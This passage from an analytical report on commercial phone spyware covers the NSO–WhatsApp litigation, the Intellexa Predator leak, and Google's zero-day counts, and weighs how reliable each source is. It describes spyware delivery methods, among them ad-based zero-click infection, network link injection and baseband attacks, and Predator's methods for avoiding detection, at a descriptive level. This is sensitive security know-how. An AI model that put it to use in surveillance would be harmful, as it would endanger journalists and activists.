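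Contacts with Candiru's servers are a stronger sign of deliberate interest. Daily Sabah's *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware* reports that investigators detected targeted connections in nine countries, with Belgium accounting for 56% of the activity. Belgium has fewer than 12 million people but hosts NATO's headquarters and most of the EU's main institutions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large share. But the investigators saw only part of the traffic, and Candiru also used its servers to track devices, so the figure doesn't show that anyone in Belgium was infected.

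Some of the activity looked more like surveillance of a whole population. According to the same report, Discover-Tech supplied nearly 2% of all digital adverts in the Palestinian territories, and about 10% on 7 April. Confiant's co-founder, Jerome Dangu, said this gave Discover-Tech very complete visibility of people's online activity there. Such tracking can be harmful even without spyware, because it can reveal where people go and whom they might be meeting.

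Nobody has published the total number of infections. Smalley notes that the report did not give the number of officials' devices that were compromised. Financiarul's *Citizen Lab avertizează că simpla afișare a unei reclame poate permite instalarea*, citing The Guardian, reports that the full number of targets is unknown.

### Why nobody can calculate a detection rate

Calculating the share of spyware attacks that technology companies detect requires knowing how many attacks take place. A company that warned 200 people about a spyware product would have identified half of the targets if there were 400, but only 2% if there were 10,000.

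Outsiders often don't know how many people a company warned or how many were attacked. Apple doesn't publish how many people it warns. WhatsApp gave a figure for Paragon, but only Paragon and its customers could know how many people they attacked through WhatsApp, let alone through other apps. Apple warned Yambio but WhatsApp didn't, so even a complete list from one company would leave out people another had identified.

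The companies also decide which discoveries to make public. They have good reason to keep some secret, since details could help attackers, but they also have commercial and legal interests. Apple sells its phones partly on their security, and Meta has been in court against NSO for years. If a company fixes the flaw behind an attack without announcing it, the public may never learn of the attack.

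The cases that become public may also involve the more careless operators. Discover-Tech accidentally left its login records open on the internet, and they showed people signing in from Israel, Europe and the Gulf. Paragon's servers shared certificates distinctive enough for an internet search to find the servers. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told Politico that the advertising findings were certainly only the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right, but these records can't show how much more there is to find.

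## What court files and leaks reveal about spyware companies

Two sets of documents provide some of the information missing from phones and server records. One is the court file from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, in which NSO executives had to testify under oath. The other is a leak from Intellexa, the maker of Predator, which journalists published in December 2025.

### Three WhatsApp exploits in succession

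WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, after detecting and blocking an attack on about 1,400 devices. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app. According to the *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, NSO used this version to install spyware on people's phones through WhatsApp's servers.

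NSO had at least three exploits of this kind, called Heaven, Eden and Erised. CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued* recounts what happened to them, citing one of WhatsApp's court filings. WhatsApp disabled Heaven in 2018 and Eden, the exploit behind the 1,400 attacks, in May 2019. NSO then developed Erised and was still using it in May 2020, months after WhatsApp sued. Further changes to WhatsApp eventually disabled it.

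The filing was one side's account, but NSO admitted the main points. NSO must have had Erised working within a year of losing Eden, and possibly much sooner. Nobody outside the company knows whether a fourth exploit followed. WhatsApp's lawyers complained in the filing, as quoted in Security Affairs, that NSO's witnesses had refused to say.

WhatsApp was only one of the routes NSO used to install its spyware. Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) reports that NSO admitted spending tens of millions of dollars a year developing ways to install it through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems. In 2020, for example, NSO had the KISMET exploit for iMessage. When NSO lost a WhatsApp exploit, its customers may therefore still have had other ways to access phones.

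NSO's head of research and development, Tamir Gazneli, also testified at the trial that the company had broken into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, according to the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter. Outsiders almost never get such a figure from a spyware company. It is too vague to calculate a detection rate, but it suggests that forensic laboratories have confirmed only a small share of Pegasus infections.

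### Who carries out an attack

NSO has long said that its government customers operate Pegasus and that it doesn't know whom they target. Court testimony has made the first claim harder to believe. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* cites a former employee of an American affiliate, who said that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". Yaron Shohat, now NSO's chief executive, said that NSO and its system, not customers, handled installing Pegasus through WhatsApp. Another executive testified that NSO had obtained the WhatsApp accounts used in the attacks and had controlled the servers that delivered the spyware and passed the stolen data to the customer.

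WhatsApp's lawyers called the customers' role "minimal". NSO's spokesman, Gil Lainer, replied that customers alone operate the system and that NSO's employees have no access to the information it gathers. Both sides were partly right, because the customer chose the target and received the data, while NSO ran the infrastructure that connected them. This fits the Polish prosecutors' account of NSO's infection server. Control of that infrastructure might have let NSO see who the targets were, as Natalia Krapiva of Access Now argued, but the testimony does not prove that anyone at NSO looked.

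### The verdict and the injunction

Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled before the trial that NSO had broken federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and its contract with WhatsApp. NSO had disclosed only part of the Pegasus code, and only to Israeli citizens in Israel. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Hamilton treated this as a breach of NSO's duty to share evidence. She therefore concluded, as a penalty rather than from direct evidence, that NSO had deliberately targeted WhatsApp's servers in California.

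That left the jury to decide only how much NSO should pay. In May 2025 it awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* that Hamilton later ruled the punitive award excessive. MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025) gives the reduced punitive award as $4,002,471, exactly nine times the compensation.

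A damages expert estimated that NSO earned at least $31 million in 2019 from customers licensed to use its WhatsApp exploits. The reduced damages are about a seventh of that, so they are unlikely to deter a spyware company on their own.

NSO had more to fear from the injunction Hamilton issued in the same order, which permanently barred it from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business". It also argued that there was no longer any harm to prevent, because its software had stopped using WhatsApp's servers to infect phones, and copying messages from a user's phone might harm the user but not WhatsApp.

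Hamilton disagreed. She reasoned that privacy is part of what WhatsApp offers its users, so anyone who defeats its encryption damages its business. She also pointed to NSO's repeated efforts to get around WhatsApp's security. Gazneli replied "this is our business" when a lawyer asked him in September 2024 whether NSO was still working on ways to do so.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not decide whether the 1,400 targets were criminals or journalists. Hamilton kept evidence of their identities and occupations from the jury, and for the injunction she treated them as people about whom nothing was known. According to The Record's *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp*, NSO could not give the court details of its customers' aims, which severely hampered its defence. The trial therefore did not test NSO's main justification for its business,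 that governments use Pegasus to fight terrorism and serious crime.

*NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case* (Smalley, 2025) reports that NSO appealed in November 2025. In December, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025).

### Meta's failed contempt request

The injunction became enforceable on 28 January 2026. It required NSO to delete its WhatsApp-related code and stop creating WhatsApp accounts. On 8 June, Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt and impose daily fines that would rise until it complied.

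The Wire (2026) sets out the two parts of Meta's case. First, Meta said it had found 23 accounts and 34 chat groups linked to NSO, all created after the injunction took effect. Many groups had names such as "Tests in Guinea 25.02.2026", and one account had sent a photograph of a desk mat with NSO's logo. Second, Meta said an NSO customer had sent malicious links to WhatsApp users in February and April, using servers that NSO ran.

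This one-click campaign had fewer than ten targets, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. One link imitated the news channel France 24. Some targets reported the messages, and WhatsApp said it had stopped the campaign before any device was compromised.

NSO's chief executive had told the court that the company no longer had any way to install Pegasus using WhatsApp. Meta argued that the links undermined his statement. The links were sent through WhatsApp but led to outside websites, so the campaign is not evidence that NSO had found a new flaw in WhatsApp.

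Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October 2026. WhatsApp had relied on one witness, the Meta investigator Andrew Blaich, who said the accounts had technical and behavioural features that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp did not disclose exactly how he had recognised them because it feared that spyware companies would use the details to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding the details. *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Hamilton also rejected the request because the injunction barred NSO from opening new accounts but did not clearly bar it from using old ones.

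The ruling leaves Meta's attribution as an allegation, but it does not show that NSO was uninvolved, because contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence".

Apple had faced the same choice and dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 because continuing risked exposing vital security information. NSO also tried to use the WhatsApp case to obtain evidence from Citizen Lab, which was not a party to the case, as Just Security describes. Court files can therefore leave out the best evidence on both sides. Technology companies hold back their detection methods, spyware companies hold back their code, and each side's lawyers choose which testimony to quote.

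### What customers pay and what exploits cost

The trial revealed what some of NSO's customers paid, which is different from the price of an exploit. The public figures come from several kinds of source:

| Type of figure | What the money buys | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSO executive's testimony | Pegasus for 15 devices at a time, for European governments, 2018–2020 | $7 million |
| NSO executive's testimony | Permission to hack phones abroad | About $1–2 million extra |
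| Damages expert's testimony | A one-year licence to use the WhatsApp exploits | Up to $6.8 million |
| Court records | Everything the CIA and FBI paid NSO | $7.6 million |
| Candiru's leaked proposal | Spyware for ten devices at a time | €16 million |
| Malwarebytes' estimate | A Chrome exploit with a sandbox escape | $100,000–300,000 |
| Zerodium's advertised offer, 2019 | A complete zero-click chain for a phone | Millions of dollars |

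Only the CIA and FBI figure shows what particular customers paid. The New York Times had reported that the CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase of NSO spyware and that the FBI bought it for testing. NSO called $7 million its "standard price", but customers may have negotiated. Candiru's figure comes from an offer to a potential customer, so it doesn't prove that anyone paid that much.

Zerodium's figure is even weaker evidence, because it is an advertised price. An exploit broker can advertise a very high price to attract researchers, then reject what they bring or pay less for it, so the advert doesn't show that anyone sold Zerodium a chain at that price. None of the figures in the table is the price of a single exploit in a confirmed sale.

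The licence prices help explain how a company can afford expensive exploits. If no licence cost more than $6.8 million, NSO must have sold at least five to earn $31 million in 2019. A spyware company can spread the cost of one exploit across all its customers, whereas a government that buys one for its own use pays the full price. But when customers share an exploit, one customer's carelessness can expose it for all of them.

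### Why Predator's links are risky to send

Intellexa's Predator spyware relies almost entirely on one-click attacks, according to Amnesty International, which checked the leaked Intellexa documents for the WAV Research Collective and the news outlets Inside Story and Haaretz. When the target opens a link, it loads an exploit for Chrome or Safari.

Each link gives the target a chance to expose the attack. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, in Pakistan, received a link over WhatsApp from an unknown number. Amnesty attributed the link to Predator based on its form and the behaviour of the server behind it. This was the first reported sign of Predator in Pakistan. Ahmed Mansoor had exposed Pegasus in much the same way in 2016.

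Intellexa therefore developed ways to make a phone open the link by itself. Two of them, Mars and Jupiter, need help from the target's mobile operator or internet provider. With Mars, the attacker waits until the target visits a website that doesn't encrypt its traffic, then inserts the link into the connection. Jupiter does the same on encrypted websites in the customer's country, if the customer has valid certificates for them. Both have become harder to use as more websites encrypt their traffic.

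Another method, Triton, works only near the target. The attacker uses a fake phone mast to push a Samsung phone onto the old 2G network, then attacks the part of the phone that handles mobile connections. It is unclear whether anyone has used Triton in recent years.

### Aladdin, an attack through adverts

Aladdin is Intellexa's system for delivering the link in an online advert. The advert can appear on an ordinary news site or in an app, and according to the company's documents, seeing it is enough to start the infection. Aladdin uses the same kind of browser exploit as a one-click attack, but the phone's owner doesn't have to be tricked into opening anything. Intellexa could therefore sell zero-click attacks without finding a flaw in an app such as iMessage.

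The attacker still has to make sure the right person sees the advert. The leaked design identifies the target by the phone's public internet address, which a government can request from mobile operators in its own country. Getting the address of someone abroad would be harder, so this version looks better suited to domestic targets than Intellexa's marketing suggests. The marketing calls Aladdin a "remote 0-click" system, and Amnesty International thinks Aladdin could infect devices anywhere in the world.

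Evidence suggests that Aladdin was more than a sales pitch. The journalism network VSquare reported that Aladdin had been under development since at least 2022. Based on its map of Predator's servers, Amnesty believes that systems in active use supported Aladdin in 2024, and found signs of further development in 2025. However, this evidence concerns Intellexa's servers and plans, not infected devices like those in the Discover-Tech case.

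All these methods need working browser exploits. Google has linked about 15 zero-days to Intellexa since 2021, or roughly three a year. A single exploit chain can use several, so the company may have had far fewer than 15 complete chains. The count leaves out any zero-days that Google didn't find or couldn't link to Intellexa.

### Remote access to customers' systems

A training video from mid-2023 shows an Intellexa instructor connecting to a customer's Predator system through TeamViewer, a common remote-access program. When a colleague asks whether it is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment". The TeamViewer window lists at least ten customers under code names such as Eagle, Falcon and Phoenix.

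For the next half hour, the instructor looks through the customer's logs. They show an apparently failed attempt to infect a device in Kazakhstan, including the link, the target's internet address and the phone's software version. A login page for Predator's main control panel also appears, with the username already filled in. Customers use that panel to choose targets and read stolen data.

Amnesty International concluded that Intellexa's staff had access to the network that held this data. The login page and the live logs support that conclusion, but the video does not show anyone opening a victim's messages, or whether the customer had approved the connection. A company needs some access to repair a customer's system, but Amnesty thought this access went far beyond what repairs required.

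Other records suggest that such access was routine. Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty's internet scans found seven likely active customers around September that year. The match could be a coincidence, and the leak covers only part of the company's records, so Amnesty did not claim that Intellexa could reach every customer at all times.

Haaretz asked Intellexa whether it had access to its customers' systems and whether the customers had agreed to that access. A lawyer for the company's founder, Tal Dilian, replied that Dilian had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else", but did not answer the specific questions. The answers could have legal consequences, because a spyware company that takes part in its customers' operations may be liable for abuses.

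### An internal check on outside forensics

The leak also let investigators compare their earlier findings with the company's own documents. The training video showed two domains that imitated Kazakh news sites. Amnesty had already identified both as Predator domains by tracking servers from outside the company, and the French security company Sekoia had identified one.

An internal document from July 2020 describes how the Predator spyware was meant to avoid discovery. Predator limited how much data it sent based on the phone's battery level and whether the phone was charging or on Wi-Fi, so that the owner would not notice unusual activity. A component called Guard made Predator delete itself in certain situations. Each customer was supposed to have separate encryption keys, so that a breach at one would not expose the others.

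The document also names files and settings inside the spyware, and the same names appear in samples that Citizen Lab recovered while investigating attacks on Egyptians in 2021. This is very strong evidence that Citizen Lab correctly attributed them to Predator. The evidence from the phone of the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis is less direct. His phone contained the same two suspicious program names, in the same folder, as an infected Egyptian iPhone, and Amnesty International now attributes both attacks to Predator with high confidence.

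These matches support the investigators' work on older versions of Predator. They reveal less about current infections, because Intellexa has had years to rename the files.

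## Counting zero-days used against phones

The 15 or so zero-days that Google has linked to Intellexa are part of a much longer list. Every year, Google's researchers count the zero-days that attackers used against all kinds of products. They can count a flaw only if somebody caught an attacker using it and the discovery became public, so the total doesn't measure how much hacking took place, though news reports often treat it that way.

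### How a flaw gets counted

Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a zero-day only if it was exploited in a real attack, or "in the wild". A demonstration by researchers doesn't qualify. In October 2026, for example, the security company Calif defeated the protections of Apple's newest iPhones, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. Apple fixed most of the flaws that month and said it knew of no attack that had used them, so they would not enter Google's count. SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* notes that some other companies call any new flaw a zero-day, even if nobody has exploited it.

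The public usually learns about an attack from the product's maker. Whoever discovers the attack reports the flaw to the maker, which fixes it and publishes a security note. If Apple knows of an attack, it adds a sentence to the note. In September 2026, Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the iPhone's drawing software, whose standard public identifier is CVE-2026-86950. Apple said it knew of a report that attackers might have used this flaw to target particular individuals, and it called the suspected attack "extremely sophisticated". It credited Meta's security team with finding the flaw, but TechRadar could not find the report Apple meant (*Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*). Apple did not confirm the attack, name the attacker or give the number of victims.

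Most of Apple's entries don't mention attacks. *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6*, for example, describes an audio flaw that could corrupt memory but doesn't mention any attacks that used it. Attackers may never have used the flaw, or they may have used it without Apple finding out.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate catalogue of exploited flaws, which federal civilian agencies must fix within a set time. SlashGear's *The Latest iOS 26 Update Blocks A Serious Security Threat* reports that CISA added the CoreGraphics flaw. The catalogue also includes n-days, so its total can't be used as a count of zero-days. CybelAngel's *Google Android Zero-Day CVE-2025-48595 Analysis* reports that CISA added a Linux flaw with a 2022 CVE number in June 2026.

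Google counts zero-days using its own investigations and public reports it considers reliable, although it can't confirm all of them. It leaves out some doubtful cases. For example, between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded several malicious images to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The images exploited a flaw in Samsung's picture software, and their file names suggested they had arrived over WhatsApp. Google studied the exploit in detail but has not confirmed that anyone used it before Samsung released a fix, so it does not class the flaw as a zero-day.

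### Google's totals and their revisions

Google's latest figures are 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. It has revised the earlier years, and before 2023 the security company Mandiant, now part of Google, published a separate count:

| Year | First published by Google | Mandiant's count | Later Google figures | Mobile zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58 | 81 | 69, then 106 | – |
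| 2022 | 41 | 55 | 63 | 6 (Mandiant) |
| 2023 | 97 | – | 98, then 100 | 17 |
| 2024 | 75 | – | 78 | 9 |
| 2025 | 90 | – | – | 15 |

The figures for 2021 vary most. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) counted 58, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) raised that to 69. *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023) gave Mandiant's figure of 81. The two teams' first joint review, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), gave 106. Charrier and colleagues now call 2023's total of 100 the record, so Google must have changed its 2021 figure again or counted it on a different basis.

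Totals can rise after publication because investigators keep discovering past attacks. The 2024 total rose from 75 to 78, and a similar correction would take the 2025 total from 90 to about 93 or 94. Comparing 90 with 78 gives an increase of 15%, but the 2024 total includes a year of corrections and the 2025 total doesn't. The increase is 20% if both totals are taken as first published.

In 2025, only 15 of the 90 flaws, or one in six, were in mobile operating systems, while 43 were in products made for organisations, such as firewalls and office servers.

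### How many attacks 15 flaws represent

Google counts individual flaws, but an attack on a phone often chains several together. If every chain used three, the 15 mobile flaws of 2025 would make five chains, and the increase from nine flaws to 15 would amount to two more chains.

Charrier and colleagues describe a real chain that used three flaws, one in Chrome, one in the software for a phone's graphics chip and one in the kernel. But dividing by three gives only a rough estimate. Google counts browsers separately from mobile operating systems, so the Chrome flaw may not be among the 15. Another chain combined a graphics flaw numbered 2025 with older flaws numbered 2023 and 2024, so it probably added only one flaw to the 2025 total. And some attacks need only one flaw. The Samsung exploit, for example, gave attackers all the photos and videos on the phone without taking over the rest of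 it.

Five is therefore a reasonable estimate if most attacks used complete chains of new flaws, but the figure would be closer to 15 if most relied on one new flaw each.

Stone counted five zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email server in 2021, but attackers used them in only two campaigns, one of which needed four flaws. If one flaw had been enough for that campaign, the total would have been two, and Exchange would have looked more secure despite being easier to attack.

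The total can also rise because each flaw works on fewer devices. Every browser sandbox escape that Google analysed in 2025 relied on a particular operating system or piece of hardware. Most Android phones have one of two families of graphics chip, Adreno or Mali, so an attacker who gets in through the graphics software needs a different flaw for each. That would add two flaws to the count even if the attacker was targeting the same people as before.

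### Who used the flaws in 2025

Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days to a type of attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *Google*, spyware vendors and their customers used 15 and probably another three, while state espionage groups used 12 and probably another three. Charrier and colleagues attribute the remaining nine, including likely cases, to criminals seeking money.

The 18 flaws attributed to vendors make up 43% of the 42 attributed flaws and 20% of all 90. If vendors also used all 48 unattributed flaws, their share would be 73% (66 of 90). Without the three likely cases, their minimum share falls from 20% to 17%.

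The top of that range is very unlikely. Vendors mainly attack phones and browsers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, and 43 of the 90 flaws were in products for organisations. If vendors used none of those 43, their share would be at most 52%. Stone and Sadowski's older figure is more informative for phones alone. They attributed over 60% of the 37 browser and mobile zero-days of 2023 to spyware vendors.

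It was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups. Vendors led by three flaws, which could be a single exploit chain. That lead could easily disappear if Google identified who used a few more flaws, particularly since state agencies may be harder to catch.

Better attribution can also make vendors look more active than before. For 2022, Mandiant tied three zero-days to spyware vendors, but it could determine a motive for only 16 of its 55 cases (29%). For 2025, Google could do so for 47% of its cases. Some of the increase from three to 18 may therefore come from investigators recognising vendors' work more often, and some from differences between the two teams' methods.

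### What makes the count too low

The largest gap in these counts is the attacks that nobody detects, and zero-click attacks are especially easy to miss. The target has no suspicious link to forward to an investigator. The exploit is usually sent straight to one phone instead of being hosted on a website, and it may run before the phone shows that a message has arrived. Google reported that no zero-click exploit had been publicly disclosed as in use in 2022, but warned that this did not mean attackers had stopped using them. Citizen Lab later dated one of the zero-click infections of Stelios Kouloglou's phone to October 2022, so attackers were still using them that year.

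NSO's court case allows a rough check on how many exploits Project Zero's list misses. Stone wrote that the list, which began in mid-2014, included only two flaws in messaging apps by the end of 2021. One was in WhatsApp and the other was the iMessage flaw behind FORCEDENTRY. But NSO alone had at least five exploits for those apps between 2018 and 2021: Heaven, Eden and Erised for WhatsApp, and KISMET and FORCEDENTRY for iMessage. The comparison is imperfect, because an exploit can abuse a service without using a flaw that would get its own entry, but it suggests that the list missed more than half of NSO's messaging exploits.

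Stone also knew of no zero-day used against a phone's Wi-Fi chip or its baseband, the part that handles mobile connections. But Intellexa's leaked documents describe Triton, which attacks the baseband on Samsung phones.

A maker can also fix a flaw without knowing that attackers were using it. Two people often find the same flaw independently, and Google thinks this has become more common. When a researcher reports a flaw that an attacker has also found, the fix breaks the attacker's exploit, but the flaw never enters the count. In September 2026, for example, Apple fixed CVE-2026-86869, a zero-click flaw in iMessage. SlashGear mentions no attack that used it, but the fix may have broken a spyware company's exploit.

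Some makers do not announce their fixes. In March 2024 SonicWall, which makes remote-access equipment, fixed a serious flaw without giving it a CVE number. Google did not learn of the flaw's use until late 2025, when it obtained an exploit that targeted devices still missing the update. If anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, the public record would probably not show it.

Slow updates also lower the count, because attackers can use known flaws instead of new zero-days. The chip designer Arm fixed a graphics flaw in October 2022, and Google found attackers using it in November. Android did not include the fix until April 2023, five months later. During that time, the flaw was technically an n-day, but even owners who installed every available update were exposed. Google called such cases a "gray area" and had counted them inconsistently. Pradeo, a mobile security company, notes that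 Android fixes still often take weeks to reach phones other than Google's Pixels.

Google counts a flaw once, no matter how many attackers use it. In July 2025, a criminal group and a second Russian group, which also carries out espionage, were using the same zero-day.

### Dates, disclosure and what Google can see

Google counts a flaw in the year it was disclosed, which may be later than the year it was used in an attack. Help Net Security's *Apple fixes zero-day flaw exploited in targeted attacks (CVE-2026-20700)* describes a flaw in dyld, the system's code loader, that attackers used in 2025 and Apple fixed in February 2026. TechRadar's *Apple fixes dangerous zero-day flaw affecting macOS, iOS and more* quotes Apple as saying it had issued two CVEs numbered 2025 in response to the same report. One investigation therefore added flaws to the counts for two years. This doesn't change the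 long-run total, but it can make a rise in attacks appear a year late.

Changes in disclosure have pushed the count up. Apple began marking exploited flaws in November 2020, and Android followed in January 2021. Stone found that 12 of the 58 zero-days of 2021 would probably have remained unknown without those marks, because the people who reported them wanted to stay anonymous. The 2020 total was 25, so the new marks account for more than a third of the increase. Because this effect happened only once, it distorts comparisons with years before 2021 but not between 2024 and 2025.

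The count is also higher for products that capable investigators watch closely. Google's teams discovered 29 of the 97 zero-days first reported for 2023, and they study other companies' products as well as Google's. Google and Meta reported Apple's two known zero-days of 2026, so Apple's total depends partly on what its competitors can see and choose to report. If nobody investigates a company's products, it can have no recorded zero-days even while its users are being attacked.

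### Whether a rise means more attacks

A rise in the zero-day count can mean more attacks or better detection. It can also mean that security has improved, since attackers who face more layers of protection need more flaws to get the same result. A fall can mean that attackers found zero-days too expensive, or that they were getting in with n-days and stolen passwords instead. Google gave both kinds of explanation for the drop from 69 to 41 in 2022.

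The evidence favours better detection and disclosure as the explanation for the 2021 increase. Apple and Android had introduced their new marks, and the number of people and organisations credited with finding zero-days doubled from ten to 20. Makers found 17 in their own products, up from five. Stone thought attackers' interest in zero-days had been growing steadily for years, but steady growth would not explain why the count more than doubled in one year.

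The mobile figures for 2025 are more ambiguous. Charrier and colleagues give three reasons for the rebound from nine zero-days to 15: several chains used three or more flaws, researchers recovered more complete chains than before, and attackers, especially spyware vendors, found new ways around phones' defences. All three could happen without more people being attacked. If researchers had found one flaw from each of nine chains in 2024 and all three flaws from each of five chains in 2025, the count would have risen from nine to 15 even though they had found fewer chains. Google has not published the number of chains for either year, so the rise is poor evidence that phones came under heavier attack.

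### The figures for 2026

Google has not yet published a zero-day total for 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *iPhone e iPad datati*, Apple had fixed two zero-days by the end of October, the dyld flaw in February and the CoreGraphics flaw in September. That total excludes four flaws used by the Coruna exploit kit, which Apple fixed on older devices. SecurityWeek counted eight for Apple in 2025. Pradeo described a 2026 Android zero-day as the fourth in six months.

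Counts that cover all kinds of products and include n-days are much higher. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 exploited flaws added to its catalogue in the first half of the year. ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026) gives 215 for the same period, citing the research group Insikt. Only 114 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws (23%) showed signs of exploitation less than a day after publication, so most of them don't help count zero-days on phones.

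Apple's count for 2026 covers only part of the year, so its fall from eight zero-days to two may not mean that iPhones were safer, though newer hardware protections may have helped. Apple was also still sending spyware warnings around the world in August and the autumn, although those attacks need not have involved new zero-days.

Apple may also be fixing more flaws before anyone catches an attacker using them. It fixed 273 in its main September release, and Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) links that number to the use of AI to search for flaws. The iOS 27.2 update in October fixed another 163, and Apple credited Anthropic's researchers with three of the fixes and OpenAI with four. If spyware companies had been using any of these flaws, they lost working exploits, but Google's count for 2026 will include those flaws only if someone finds evidence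 of the attacks.

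## Why most exposed campaigns belong to spyware customers

Customers of spyware vendors carried out most of the phone attacks that investigators have exposed. This may be because they carry out most zero-click attacks. It may also be because top-tier agencies, which build their own exploit chains, give investigators fewer chances to notice their attacks. The small number of exposed agency attacks is reassuring only if agencies rarely attack phones, rather than being harder to catch.

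The governments that buy spyware and those that build their own overlap. Clement Lecigne of Google told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states", and an agency that can build exploits may still buy some. Panagiotopoulos cites an Axios report that several Israeli agencies were probably using Pegasus after the Hamas attack of October 2023. He also cites a Times of London claim that the CIA used Pegasus in 2026 to send false messages to Iranian leaders, although John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab objected that the claim had no clear source. A Pegasus infection therefore doesn't rule out a top-tier agency, so it is more useful to compare tools that a government bought with tools that it built.

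### How many people customers attack

Far more governments can buy an exploit chain than can build one. In *The Proliferation of Zero-days*, Schneier (2021) relays the argument that most countries buy powerful exploits because they lack the talent or infrastructure to develop them. According to an essay published by the University of Toronto's Munk School, spyware has given almost any country forms of surveillance once limited to a few major powers.

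Citizen Lab's scans found servers for commercial spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018 (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, *A tale of two cybers*, 2020). Better scanning may explain some of that growth.

Each customer also has reason to attack many people. Licences limit only how many people a customer can watch at once, so switching to a new target costs little extra. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cited by PYMNTS, says that being targeted doesn't necessarily mean someone is a high priority, because surveillance has become so easy and cheap. NSO testified that it broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, which is consistent with customers attacking many people.

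This is good evidence that spyware customers attack more people than agencies with their own tools do. It is much weaker evidence of who has more exploit chains, because a vendor can use one chain against thousands of people.

### Why customers are easier to catch

According to Google, vendors sell an exploit chain together with the spyware and the servers needed to run it. Customers who use the same chain share the risk of exposure. After Citizen Lab found FORCEDENTRY on a Saudi activist's phone, Apple's fix also stopped attackers from using it against updated phones in Bahrain. Investigators also get leads from reused server set-ups and careless mistakes, such as Paragon's distinctive certificates and Discover-Tech's open login records.

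Exposure also depends on who the victims are. A journalist or activist who receives a strange message can forward it to Access Now or Citizen Lab, and has little reason to keep the attack secret. These groups then look for similar attacks on other members of civil society, so one case often leads them to more.

Security companies rarely report on commercial spyware attacks. For *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only eight of the company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Most of the public record on this spyware therefore depends on a few groups such as Deibert's Citizen Lab, and the paper acknowledges that independent reporting has its own bias towards civil society.

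Security companies' reports have a different bias, which should make some agencies more visible. The reports are partly advertisements, so companies prefer to publish on unusual methods, prominent victims and notorious attackers. Of the 40 threats to civil society that companies attributed to a state, they attributed 35 (88%) to China, Russia or Iran. But the companies mainly watch the networks of paying organisations, which may not include an official's personal phone.

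Reports on even a well-known hacking group can vary in which victims they mention, depending on who investigates. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one campaign by APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, while governments made up 24%. But only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

A top-tier agency can avoid many of the risks that customers take. It can save an exploit chain for a handful of people and use separate servers and implants for each operation, so that one discovery doesn't lead to the next. Its targets are more likely to be foreign officials, soldiers or suspected terrorists, who probably won't take their phones to Citizen Lab. Their own government may keep quiet if it finds the spyware. Panagiotopoulos points out that in wartime, investigators may never reach the phone, or the evidence may be destroyed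 first. Outsiders don't know how many people an agency attacks with each chain, so they can't tell how large its advantage is.

### Two groups with 20 chains each

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose spyware customers and agencies each have 20 exploit chains. Customers use each chain against 200 people, and agencies use each of theirs against 10. Each target has a 1% chance of exposing the chain, for example by giving their phone to an investigator in time.

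If each target has a 1% chance of exposing the chain, the chance that none of 200 targets exposes it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chain therefore has about an 87% chance of being exposed. With ten targets, that chance is about 10%.

| Invented example | Spyware customers | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chains held | 20 | 20 |
| People attacked with each chain | 200 | 10 |
| People attacked in total | 4,000 | 200 |
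| Chance that a chain is exposed | 87% | 10% |
| Chains expected to become known | About 17 | About 2 |

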